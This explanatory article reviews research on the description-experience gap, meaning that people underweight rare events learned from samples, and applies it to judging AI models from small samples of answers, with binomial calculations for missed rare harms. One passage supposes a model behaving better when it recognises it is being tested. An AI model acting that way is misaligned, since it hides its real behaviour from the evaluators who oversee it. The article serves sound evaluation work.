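# Do people underweight rare harmful AI outputs when they judge models from small samples?

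## What is the description-experience gap, and why might it matter for testing AI models?

The description-experience gap is a finding from the psychology of decision-making that people tend to choose as if a rare event were more likely than it is when they read its probability, but less likely than it is when they learn about it by watching outcomes. Psychologists have studied the gap mostly with small monetary gambles. It may also matter for testing AI models, because people often judge a language model by reading some of its answers, and dangerous answers may be rare.

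*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a parent and a doctor considering the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. A parent who looked up the official figures at the time would have learned that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. The doctor has the same figures but also remembers many patients, almost none of whom had either reaction. If the weight people give a rare event depends on how they learned about it, the parent and the doctor may disagree about the vaccination even though their information is equivalent.

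Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, calculated how many doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine a doctor would have to give to see such a side effect firsthand. At a rate of 2 seizures per 10,000 doses, a doctor would have to give 3,466 doses for an even chance of seeing at least one seizure, and 23,024 doses for a 99% chance. Both papers use vaccination as an illustration, but the measurements of the gap come from laboratory gambles.

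### Probabilities, decision weights and beliefs

The parent in this example makes a decision from description, which means choosing after reading the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Weather forecasts and medicine leaflets also let people decide this way. A doctor who relied only on past patients would make a decision from experience, which means choosing after observing outcomes one at a time, with no stated probabilities. People decide from experience when they cross a busy street or put off backing up a hard drive.

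To tell whether someone gives a rare event too much or too little importance, researchers need a benchmark. The oldest is expected value, which multiplies each outcome *x* by its probability *p* and adds up the results:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Hertwig and colleagues asked students to choose between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The sure loss was slightly better, since the gamble's expected value was −3.2. Of the students who read the probabilities, 64% chose the sure loss. Only 28% of those who learned the outcomes by sampling did, and the rest took the gamble.

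Expected value is a poor description of how people actually choose. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli replaced the amount of money with its utility, or subjective value, which grows more slowly as the amount rises. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky went further with prospect theory, in which a decision weight takes the place of the probability. For a gamble that yields *x* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, the theory gives

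V = w(p) × v(x)

where *v(x)* is the subjective value of the outcome and *w(p)* is its decision weight, the influence that the outcome has on the choice. When *w(p)* is larger than *p*, the person overweights the outcome. When it is smaller, the person underweights it.

Researchers infer people's decision weights from their choices. Suppose people choose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. If a loss of 32 counts exactly 32/3 times as much as a loss of 3, a person who takes the sure loss acts as if the rare loss had a weight above 3/32, or about 0.094, and a person who takes the gamble acts as if its weight were below that. Choosing the sure loss is therefore compatible with an accurate weight of 0.10. But prospect theory assumes that each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before, which raises the threshold and makes the sure loss harder to explain without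 some overweighting. An inferred weight always depends on what the researcher assumes about the value of money, which is one reason to look at many choice problems.

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) sets out the version of the theory that later work on the gap uses as its reference point. In this version, people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones, because impossibility and certainty act as natural boundaries and a change in probability matters more the closer it is to one of them. For example, raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 0.1 has more effect than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. Overweighting small probabilities can explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Tversky and Kahneman also cautioned, importantly for very rare harms, that the weighting is irregular near zero, where people may either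 greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it completely.

A decision weight is also different from a belief. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviewed studies in which experimenters asked participants how often a rare event had appeared in their samples. Their estimates were about right or a little too high, so a person can know roughly how often something happened and still choose as if it happened less often. Hertwig and Wulff stress that underweighting is measured against the event's true probability, not its frequency in the person's own sample. Someone who never drew the loss of 32 therefore counts as underweighting it, even if they handled everything they did see correctly. Underweighting can come from an unlucky sample or from neglect of what the person saw, and much of the research on the gap is an attempt to separate these two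 causes.

"Rare" is loosely defined in this literature. Hertwig and colleagues counted an event as rare if its probability was 0.20 or less, and called this definition somewhat arbitrary.

### How psychologists study decisions from experience

In the standard experiment, participants see two buttons on a computer screen. Each button stands for a gamble whose outcomes and probabilities they do not know, and each click draws one outcome at random. Researchers run three versions of this experiment and compare participants' choices with those of people who read a full description of the same gambles.

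In the sampling paradigm, looking and choosing are separate stages. The participant clicks on either button, in any order and as often as they like. A click might show −32 or 0, but it costs nothing. When they feel confident, they stop and name the button they prefer. The computer then draws once more from that button, and this last outcome counts for real money. Hertwig and colleagues tested 100 students at the Technion in Haifa in their 2004 experiment. Half sampled in this way, and the other half read descriptions.

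In the partial-feedback paradigm, every click pays or costs something, and the participant sees only the result of the button they pressed. Participants must therefore choose between exploration (trying a button to learn about it) and exploitation (pressing the button that has done best so far). A participant who avoids a button stops learning about it. In the studies that Hertwig and Erev describe, participants typically made 100 such choices for each pair of gambles.

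The full-feedback paradigm works the same way, except that after each click the screen also shows what the other button would have paid. Participants learn about both gambles whichever button they press, so they don't have to give up earnings to learn about the other gamble.

These differences let researchers test whether repeated choice explains the gap. The early experiments used feedback on repeated choices, whereas the classic studies of described gambles asked for a single choice, so repetition alone might have caused the contrast. Hertwig and colleagues tested this with the sampling paradigm, in which only one choice counts. Across the six problems, their results closely matched those of the earlier repeated-choice experiment (a correlation of 0.93), which suggests that the gap comes from experience rather than repetition. Hertwig and Erev concluded that the gap appears in all three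 paradigms, although its size depends on the kind of choice.

### Why a model's answers resemble random draws

A language model builds its answer one word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and in ordinary use the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable fragment, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. A number called the random seed determines the random picks. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on another.

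Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. He put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, each at four temperatures and with five random seeds, and used an automated judge to label every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5% to 12%, partly because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

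Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, models each answer as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure, which depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. Testers can't see that probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a single output shows only whether the behaviour occurred. A tester is in much the same position as a participant who clicks on an unlabelled button and sees the outcome but not the odds.

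A model can have a small chance of complying with a harmful request, so one that refuses once may well comply on a later attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers from each of five models to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave one answer per request at temperature zero, 1.6% of the requests yielded a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0, 74.0% of the requests had yielded at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, another small open model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the difference probably comes from the method, because the temperature also changed and one false alarm by the automated judge among 10,000 answers was enough to count a request as having yielded a harmful answer.

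Chance also affects which prompts a model receives. Angell and colleagues distinguish the distribution of outputs, the different answers that one prompt can produce, from the distribution of inputs, the different prompts that people send. Someone who uses a model for a month samples from both. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published rates that combine the two in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They applied automated graders to real ChatGPT conversations. For every 100,000 GPT-5.1 answers, the graders classed 38.0 as hateful (about 1 in 2,600) and 2.0 as extremist (1 in 50,000). *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that the rates of different failures in OpenAI models spanned four orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues note that even a model with a one-in-a-million chance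 of a harmful answer would produce one such answer a day on average if it received a million queries a day.

These rates are far below any tested in the classic experiments, so any claim that the gap holds here is an extrapolation. The rarest event in the 2004 study had a probability of 0.025, about 66 times the rate of hateful answers from GPT-5.1.

Testing a model differs from clicking a button in other ways. The gamble behind a button stays the same with every click, but changing a prompt also changes the probability of harm. A button's result is an unambiguous number, whereas a person or a program has to judge whether an answer is harmful. In Larsen's study, two automated judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both had labelled. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that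 GPT-5.2 classified real conversations as tests 5.4% of the time and traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers will see harmful answers less often than the public will.

### Three groups who might show the gap

An evaluator is a person who tests a model on chosen inputs to judge how it behaves. Safety benchmarks typically collect one answer to each prompt, as Broadwater notes, so an evaluator may read several hundred acceptable answers and no harmful one before advising on a release. This resembles the sampling paradigm, in which people draw samples freely and then make one decision that counts. The evaluator is in a position like the doctor's, while a manager who only reads a failure rate in a report is closer to the parent. The question is whether a rare harmful answer influences the advice of evaluators who learn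 about a model mainly from its answers less than its true rate warrants.

Red-teamers search for inputs that produce harmful behaviour. Their samples contain more failures than ordinary use does, and they hope to find failures, so it is hard to predict from the laboratory result how they will weigh one. They may discount a harmful answer that took them a thousand attempts to produce, or they may let it dominate their view of the model.

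Users learn about a model from their own conversations, bear the consequences of each answer they rely on, and seldom find out what another source would have told them. Their situation is therefore closest to the partial-feedback paradigm. A long run of good answers might lead them to stop checking, as if a seriously wrong or dangerous answer were less likely than it is.

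## How large is the gap, and in which choices does it appear?

Greg Barron and Ido Erev published the first direct comparison in 2003, using the feedback paradigm, in *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions*. In one problem, one button paid 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while the other always paid 3. According to Hertwig and colleagues, 63% chose the gamble across the trials. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same two options to people in 1979, only 20% chose the gamble. The rare event is the 20% chance of getting nothing, and a person who underweights it will find the gamble too attractive.

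That contrast is weak evidence on its own, because the two groups took part in different studies more than twenty years apart. Barron and Erev also recruited their own description groups. They made ten comparisons between described and experienced choices and found a statistically significant difference in only four, according to *The description-experience gap* (Viúdez, Keating and Arantes, 2021).

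### The six problems of 2004

Hertwig and colleagues took the six problems in their 2004 experiment from that work. Each student faced three, so for each problem, 25 students read a description and 25 sampled it. The stakes were low. Students received $4.50 for turning up and gained or lost 2 cents per point.

The table shows how many students in each group chose the option that contained the rare event.

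| Option with the rare event | Other option | Rare event | Chose it after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing (bad) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (good) | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing 32 (bad) | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing nothing (good) | 72% | 44% |
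| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 (good) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (good) | 64% | 12% |

If people underweight rare events after sampling, they should choose an option more often than readers do when its rare event is bad, and less often when its rare event is good. All six differences were in the predicted direction and averaged 36 percentage points. Only the 20-point difference in the second problem could easily be due to chance.

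The problem with a 10% chance of losing 32 comes closest to a harmful model output, because usually nothing happens and occasionally something bad does. In money, the choice was between losing 6 cents for certain and a 10% chance of losing 64 cents, an average loss of 6.4 cents. Most samplers chose the gamble, which was worse by less than half a cent on average. The result shows that how people learn the odds can reverse a majority preference between two nearly equal options, but not that people would accept a much worse gamble after sampling it. With only 25 people in each group, the 36-point difference has a margin of error of about 26 points.

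### What the pooled studies show

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled the studies that used the sampling paradigm. Most of the researchers they asked for raw data supplied it. The 80 data sets they collected contained 45,239 decisions from experience by 4,400 participants and 31,353 decisions from description by 2,208 participants. To estimate the gap, they kept only data from studies that had comparable experience and description groups, let participants decide when to stop sampling, and included no attempt to shrink the gap.

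The simpler of the two measures of the gap, discrete underweighting, counts choices consistent with giving a rare event too little weight. Examples are taking a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 and turning down a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32. Such choices were 9.7 percentage points more common among people who sampled than among people who read the probabilities. The odds of making such a choice were 1.43 times as high for those who sampled.

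The alternative measure predicts each choice using prospect theory, with the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from described gambles in 1992. Those values overweight small probabilities, so, as expected, the predictions fit samplers less well than readers, by 13.4 points. The measures give similar results, but they make the same prediction in only 67% of cases.

The gap appeared in 21 of 33 data sets when measured by discrete underweighting, and in 29 of 35 when measured by the prospect-theory measure. A single new experiment of this kind could therefore plausibly show no gap, or even a reversed one.

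Journals may be more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which would inflate any average of published results. Wulff and colleagues checked for this with funnel plots, which show each study's result against its precision and become lopsided if small studies with weak results are missing. They found a slight asymmetry and reported that filling in the studies that seemed to be missing did not affect the results. They also requested unpublished data, and remarked that journals had published studies on both sides because some researchers disputed the gap.

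### Safe alternatives and rarer events

The gap averages about 10 points, but it is about 20 points on either measure when one option is safe, meaning that its outcome is certain. When both options are risky, the gap is 2.1 points on discrete underweighting (standard error 1.7) and 7.5 points on the prospect-theory measure. Hertwig and Wulff later reported averages of 18.7 points with a safe option and 7 without one.

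The measures disagree partly because they handle choices between two risky options differently. These choices often involve two fairly small probabilities, such as a 20% chance of winning 4 and a 25% chance of winning 3. Discrete underweighting uses only the smaller probability, whereas prospect theory weights both. Wulff and colleagues suggest that the prospect-theory measure may be better for such choices.

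The overall average also depends on the mix of problems, so the averages for each kind of choice are more informative. Most studies offered a safe option, but only 28% of the choices in the analysis included one, because two large studies from 2016 contributed more than half of the choices between two risky options.

Decisions about AI models can have either structure. An evaluator who must recommend releasing or delaying a model compares an uncertain option with one whose consequences may be fairly predictable. A company choosing between two chatbots that each sometimes fail compares two risky options. If the results from gambles apply to these decisions, the gap should be larger for the evaluator than for the company, although these experiments tested neither decision.

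The gap is also larger for rarer outcomes. With a safe alternative in the sampling paradigm, the gap on discrete underweighting was 23.5 points when the rarest outcome had a probability up to about 0.15, and 17.1 points when it was more common. Wulff and colleagues say that rarity made a difference only when one option was safe. But in their averages for two risky options, the gap was also larger for the rarer outcomes, at 6.7 points compared with −2.7 for the more common ones, where a negative number means a reversed gap.

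Three other factors are relevant to anyone who hopes that professionals would do better than students:

- Practice reduced the gap. It was smaller for problems that came later in a session, although only a small subset of the studies had recorded the order.
- Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference. Laboratory bonuses are usually small, so this says little about decisions with serious consequences.
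- Losses produced a larger gap than gains on the prospect-theory measure, but not on discrete underweighting.

Practice within one session is also a long way from a career of testing, so the evidence on practice is only suggestive for professionals.

Hertwig and Wulff list areas outside gambling where researchers have also found differences between described and experienced choices, including consumer choice, financial risk-taking, medical judgment, strategic games, causal reasoning and visual search. They caution that not all of these differences involve overweighting or underweighting of rare events. The list therefore shows that the way people learn matters in many areas, but the findings don't all replicate the same effect.

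### When every choice counts

The gap seems at first to be much larger in the feedback paradigm. In a smaller analysis of studies with partial feedback, Wulff and colleagues found an average gap of 21.4 points on discrete underweighting and 18.6 on the prospect-theory measure, compared with 9.7 and 13.4 in the sampling paradigm.

Most of this difference may come from the problems the studies used. A safe option was included in 86% of the choices in the partial-feedback studies, compared with 28% in the sampling studies. The next table compares similar choices, using discrete underweighting.

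| Kind of choice | Probability of the rarest outcome | Gap with sampling | Gap with partial feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe option | Up to about 0.15 | 23.5 points | 27.6 points |
| One safe option | Above about 0.15 | 17.1 points | −4.3 points |
| Two risky options | Up to about 0.15 | 6.7 points | 13.0 points |
| Two risky options | Above about 0.15 | −2.7 points | −2.0 points |

When people choose between a safe option and one with a rare outcome, the two paradigms give similar results. The partial-feedback estimates are less reliable, because they come from only a few articles and Wulff and colleagues worked from published summaries instead of raw data.

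A gap of 20 points could arise because readers overweight the rare event, because people with experience underweight it, or both. In the same analysis, the share of experienced choices that fitted underweighting ranged from 45% to 76% across the nine partial-feedback data sets and was above half in seven of them. Underweighting was therefore common but far from universal. Erev's review of this work, *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, says that with feedback most people behave as if they believe that "it won't happen to me".

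The 2021 review by Viúdez and colleagues covers both paradigms. It includes 31 publications with 5,009 participants, but its literature search ended in May 2017. The team measured the gap in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which makes studies with different scales comparable. The gap was 0.58 with feedback and 0.35 with sampling.

In the feedback studies, people who learned from experience chose options with a good rare event less often than people who read descriptions did (*d* = −0.56), and chose options with a bad rare event more often (*d* = 0.60). This is the review's clearest support for the usual pattern, in which people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. The effect is about the same size for good and bad events.

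The comparison between paradigms is harder to interpret. For that analysis, Viúdez and colleagues used the absolute size of each difference, so a reversed gap counted as a gap and chance variation pushed the averages up. They did not adjust for the kinds of problem in each paradigm. In their feedback data, 246 of the 264 comparisons included a safe option, which would by itself make the feedback gap look larger. They also treated each gambling problem as a separate result, although many came from the same participants, so their margins of error are probably too narrow.

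With those reservations, the review's other results mostly agree with the earlier ones. In feedback studies, the absolute gap was 0.63 with a safe option and 0.39 without one, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. The exception was that the gap was smaller for losses than for gains (0.52 against 0.65). Wulff and colleagues found the opposite on one of their measures for sampling, so it is unclear whether the gap is larger for bad outcomes in general.

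The review also found that the gap was about half as large when experimenters described the odds with frequencies or diagrams instead of probabilities (0.30 against 0.64), though only 20 comparisons used these formats. People may understand "two in every ten" more easily than "a probability of 0.2", in which case some of the gap comes from how they read numbers rather than from learning by experience.

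### Choosing between a described option and a sampled one

In all these experiments, each participant learned about both options in the same way. In real choices, people often know one option from experience and the other only from a description. A patient may compare a familiar medicine with a new one they have only read about in a leaflet, and a company may compare a model its staff have used for months with a rival it knows only from a safety report.

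*Is There a Description–Experience Gap* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) reports two experiments on this situation, one with 219 students in Germany and one with 248 people online in the United States. One group read about both options, another sampled both, and a mixed group read about one option and sampled the other. Each participant made 112 choices, four of them only to check attention.

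Participants in the mixed group did not give more weight to the rarest outcome when it belonged to the described option, as they should have if the gap held there. In the first experiment, 51% of choices were consistent with overweighting when the described option contained the rarest outcome, and 53% were when the sampled option did. In the second experiment, the figure was 53% in both cases. Participants also showed no reliable preference for the described or the sampled option as such.

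Tiede and colleagues then estimated decision weights from the choices, using a standard formula from prospect theory:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ equals 1, the weight equals the probability, and when γ is below 1, small probabilities receive too much weight. In the first experiment, γ was 0.81 for people who read about both options and 0.62 for people who sampled both. For an outcome with a probability of 0.10, these values give weights of about 0.14 and 0.18. In the mixed group, the weights for the same outcome were about 0.16 for described options and 0.18 for sampled ones, but the difference was too uncertain to count as real. The calculation uses the frequencies participants saw, so a sampler's weight can be above 0.10 even if their choices underweight the true probability.

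The likely explanation is that people who compare two options try to make them comparable. Tiede and colleagues point out that differences between description and experience appear when people price each option separately. Someone who judges a model on its own might therefore show a gap that disappears when they compare it with another model, but no experiment described here tested this with AI.

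The mixed group may also have shown no gap because the participants drew more outcomes than people usually do. In a computer simulation based on the estimated weights, the gap was 1.5 points with 20 draws and 4.9 points with 5 draws.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Ert and Trautmann (2014), whose work Tiede and colleagues summarise, offered participants two options with identical odds, describing one and letting them sample the other. Participants chose the sampled option more often when a win was more likely, as the usual gap would lead us to expect. The analysis did not account for the outcomes each person had drawn, so unlucky samples could explain the result.

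### Recent results that complicate the pattern

Tiede and colleagues also got a different result from the ordinary comparison between people who sampled both options and people who read about both. In their first experiment, the usual gap was reversed: 55% of choices fitted overweighting in the sampling group and 49% in the reading group. The reversal appeared in five of the six problems from 2004. In the second experiment, the groups did not differ significantly, and the gap was in the usual direction in four of those six problems.

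Tiede and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to longer sampling and to problems that mostly offered two risky options. They also used a broader measure, scoring the rarest outcome in every problem even when its probability was above 0.20, as it was in about a third of them. The results fit the conditions that Wulff and colleagues had identified and show that the gap is not a fixed feature of learning from experience.

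In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) mainly studied the choices of language models but also recruited 360 people for comparison. Participants read either the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Reading a list differs from both pure description and ordinary sampling, and it resembles what an evaluator does when reading through a file of model answers that someone else collected.

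The estimated γ was 0.79 with stated odds and 0.92 with lists. People who read lists overweighted small probabilities less than people who read the odds, but showed no sign of underweighting them. The estimate is fragile because the experiment used only three pairs of gambles, and γ was 0.13 with stated odds in an alternative version of the model. Ge and colleagues advise against treating such values as precise.

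Different kinds of experience can also lead to different choices. *The Experience-Experience Gap* reports an experiment in which participants learned about treasure chests through two tasks. In one task, they preferred chests with mostly modest outcomes and a few very good ones (a positive skew), as people usually do with described gambles. In the other, which consisted of repeated choices, the preference reversed in their choices and disappeared in their predictions of how happy they would be. This analysis was exploratory and outside the preregistered plan. It suggests that the gap may depend on whether a task lets people learn the full range of outcomes, so one average may not apply to every way of getting to know a model.

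### How low the tested probabilities go

Hertwig and Wulff report an average gap of 13.3 points in the sampling paradigm for outcomes with a probability of 0.05 or less, but none of the six problems from 2004 had an outcome with a probability below 0.025. Wulff and colleagues grouped the problems into probability bands 0.04 wide to plot the gap against rarity, so an event that happens once in 30 trials can fall in the same band as one that happens once in 3,000.

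Viúdez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the feedback studies, *d* = 0.791 − 1.418*p*, where *d* is the absolute gap and *p* is the probability of the rare event. The predicted gap grows as the event gets rarer, from 0.51 at a probability of 0.20 to 0.72 at 0.05, but it can never rise above 0.79. The line therefore predicts almost the same gap for an output that occurs once in 2,600 answers, as hateful answers from GPT-5.1 did in OpenAI's data, as for one that occurs once in 50,000. The studies contain little evidence about such low rates, so that prediction comes from the choice of a straight line.

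Hardly anyone who samples a few dozen answers will see an event that happens once in 2,600, so most samplers will choose as if it did not exist. The size of the gap then depends mainly on how readers treat the stated probability. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may exaggerate a tiny probability or ignore it. The gap could be large if readers exaggerate it, but if they ignore it, they would make the same choice as samplers, and there would be no gap even though both groups underweighted the event.

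## How often does a small sample miss a rare event?

Whether someone sees a rare event depends on how often it happens and how many times they look. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, so that each answer is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. If the answers are independent, meaning that one answer does not change the odds of the next, these probabilities multiply. The chance that *n* answers include no harmful one is

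P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 10, the chance that two answers are both harmless is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that 20 answers are all harmless is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The table gives the chance of seeing no harmful answer at this rate and at lower ones.

| True rate | 20 answers | 100 answers | 520 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
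|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 81.8% | 36.6% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.0% | 90.5% | 59.4% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

An event that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many answers to find. When *p* is small, the formula is close to e^(−np), where *np* is the expected number of events in the sample. If that number is one, the sample still has about a 37% chance of containing none.

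The column for 520 answers matches the size of AdvBench, one of eight test suites that Kaur examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). A suite that size will almost certainly expose a failure that occurs once in 100 answers, but will probably miss one that occurs once in 1,000. The largest of the eight had 2,100 items and would miss a 1-in-10,000 failure 81% of the time.

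The problem is worse for any single prompt, because benchmarks usually collect only one to three answers to each (Broadwater, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, three answers will all be harmless 97% of the time. Small samples can also rank models wrongly. Angell and colleagues found that a Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more once they had drawn about 1,000 answers per request.

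### Accurate on average, but often too low

Small samples are not biased on average. If many people each draw *n* answers and work out the share that were harmful, the average of their shares will be close to *p*. But more of them will usually be too low than too high. The binomial distribution gives the chance of seeing the event exactly *k* times:

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which the rare event has a probability of 0.1. The expected number of events is two; 285 people see exactly two, 323 see more, and 392 see fewer, including about 122 who see none. A person can see at most two events below the expected number but up to 18 above it, so it takes more low samples to balance the high ones.

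Statisticians call this lopsidedness skew. For the binomial distribution it equals

skew = (1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p))

With 20 draws, the distribution of the number of times an event appears has a skew of 0.6 if the event's probability is 0.1 and 2.2 if it is 0.01. The skew shrinks as the sample grows.

In the example above, only 39% of people see the rare outcome less often than expected, so Wulff and colleagues go too far when they write that a majority will in any finite sample. A majority is certain to see too few events when the expected number is below about 0.7, because more than half of the samples then contain none. Tests for rare harms are often in this range. Twenty answers from a model that fails 1% of the time contain 0.2 failures on average, and 82% of such samples contain none.

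### How few draws people take

In the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, students drew a median of 15 times across both buttons. For the gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32, the median student drew seven times from the risky button, and 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32.

Across the six problems, 78% of the samples contained the rare event less often than expected. Skew alone is unlikely to explain a figure this high, so 78% is a poor guide to what other samplers will see. In the two problems with an 80% chance of winning or losing 4, the 20% outcome came up less often than expected in 49 of 50 samples. With seven draws per sample, chance would produce this shortfall in only about 58% of samples.

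The students' choices were closely related to the outcomes they happened to see. When a good rare event had come up less often than expected, they chose the option that contained it 23% of the time, compared with 58% when it had come up at least as often as expected. For bad rare events, the figures were 92% and 50%.

In the meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues, participants in 55 data sets decided when to stop sampling, and the median was 20 draws across both options, or roughly ten from each. The median was 14 when one option was safe and 22 when both were risky. In 36% of the 40,246 trials, participants never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. The frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of cases, although a match is often impossible (seven draws cannot show a rate of exactly 10%).

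People sometimes take larger samples. In *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* (Kopsacheilis, 2017), 79 participants drew coloured cards from one virtual deck at a time, with no delay between draws. They took a median of 30 cards per deck and missed one of the two colours in only 10% of cases, compared with 44% in the 2004 experiment. They also drew more from decks with a rarer colour, which suggests that people can adjust their effort to the problem. But the rarest colour had a probability of 0.025, and 30 draws would miss a 1-in-1,000 event 97% of the time.

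The binomial calculation also assumes that people can't choose which outcomes they see. *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in which they could. In it, 180 people saw the share of customers who had given a product each star rating, then opened 10 or 20 reviews from whichever ratings they liked. Participants took 11% to 12% of their reviews from the rarest rating, which made up 1% of the total. For someone opening ten reviews, this is about one, so participants may have been checking every rating rather than favoring rare ones. The result still shows that people who know where to find rare cases can see far more of them than they would by sampling at random. When participants estimated the product's average score, they only partly corrected for this imbalance.

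### Why people stop so soon

Each draw takes only a few seconds, but laboratory stakes are small and participants have other things to do. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, cite two experiments by Hau and colleagues in which the median number of draws rose from 11 to 33 when payoffs were ten times larger. Competition reduces sampling. In a study that Wulff and colleagues summarise, people who faced a competitor drew once, while those who did not drew 18 times. The prospect of losing money rather than winning it added fewer than two draws on average.

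Limited memory may also be a reason people draw so few samples, since seven draws per button is close to the number of items people can hold in mind, but the evidence for this is weak. One early study found that people with better short-term memory drew more (a correlation of 0.38), but later studies found no reliable relationship. Kopsacheilis gave some participants an on-screen record of the cards they had drawn. They drew a median of 30 cards per deck, compared with 28 for participants without the record, and the difference was not statistically significant.

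Another reason, proposed by Hertwig and Pleskac, is that small samples make the options look more different than they are, which they call the amplification effect. Suppose someone must choose between 3 for sure and a 10% chance of 32, whose expected values differ by only 0.2. If they draw seven times from the gamble, the most likely result is seven zeros, which makes the sure option look better by 3, or 15 times the true difference. If the 32 comes up once, the gamble averages 4.57 and looks better by 1.57. No sample of seven can show a smaller difference than that, so one option always looks clearly better.

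The effect follows from a general rule, which is that the average size of a difference can't be smaller than the size of the average difference:

E|mean of A − mean of B| ≥ |EV of A − EV of B|

Small samples exaggerate the difference between two options on average, because sampling errors cancel out when we average the signed differences but not when we average their sizes. Hertwig and Pleskac calculated this effect for 1,000 random pairs of gambles whose expected values differed by 15.2 on average. The average difference between the sample means was 23.1 with two draws from each gamble, 17.2 with ten, and almost the same as the true difference with 25. In the data that Wulff and colleagues collected, the median difference between two options was about 40% of the better option's value for people who sampled and 19% for people who read descriptions.

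To test whether this makes choices feel easier, Hertwig and Pleskac recruited 265 students. One group read the true probabilities, another sampled, and a third read the frequencies that the samplers had seen. On a scale from 1 (extremely easy) to 6 (extremely difficult), the median rating was 3 for the first group, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. The third group had done no sampling, so the content of the samples must have made their choices easier. The experiment did not show that people stop sampling because choices feel easier. If that were the only reason, they would stop after one or two draws, when the amplification is greatest.

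Stopping early is sometimes reasonable. In the same calculation, someone who always chose the gamble with the higher sample mean would pick the better one about 60% of the time after one draw from each and 81% of the time after seven. Going from 10 draws to 20 added only 2 percentage points. But the probabilities in those gambles ranged evenly from 0 to 1, which means few outcomes were rare, and the result does not carry over to rare harms. Suppose an evaluator reads 20 answers from each of two models, one that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 2% of the time. The evaluator has a 55% chance of seeing no failures from either model, which would make them look equally safe. Any observed difference in failure rates would be at least 5 percentage points, although the true difference is 1.

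### Fifty testers and one model

The same arithmetic applies when many people test one model. If 50 testers each read 20 answers from a model that fails 1% of the time, each tester has a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of seeing no failures, so about 41 testers will see none. The other nine or so will see at least one failure in 20 answers, a rate of 5% or more, so no tester will observe the true rate.

Together the testers have read 1,000 answers, which should contain about ten failures. The actual number will be between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, so the pooled answers will usually show that the model fails and roughly how often. But if the testers only voted on whether the model seemed safe, each judging by their own sample, about 41 would say yes and nine would say no.

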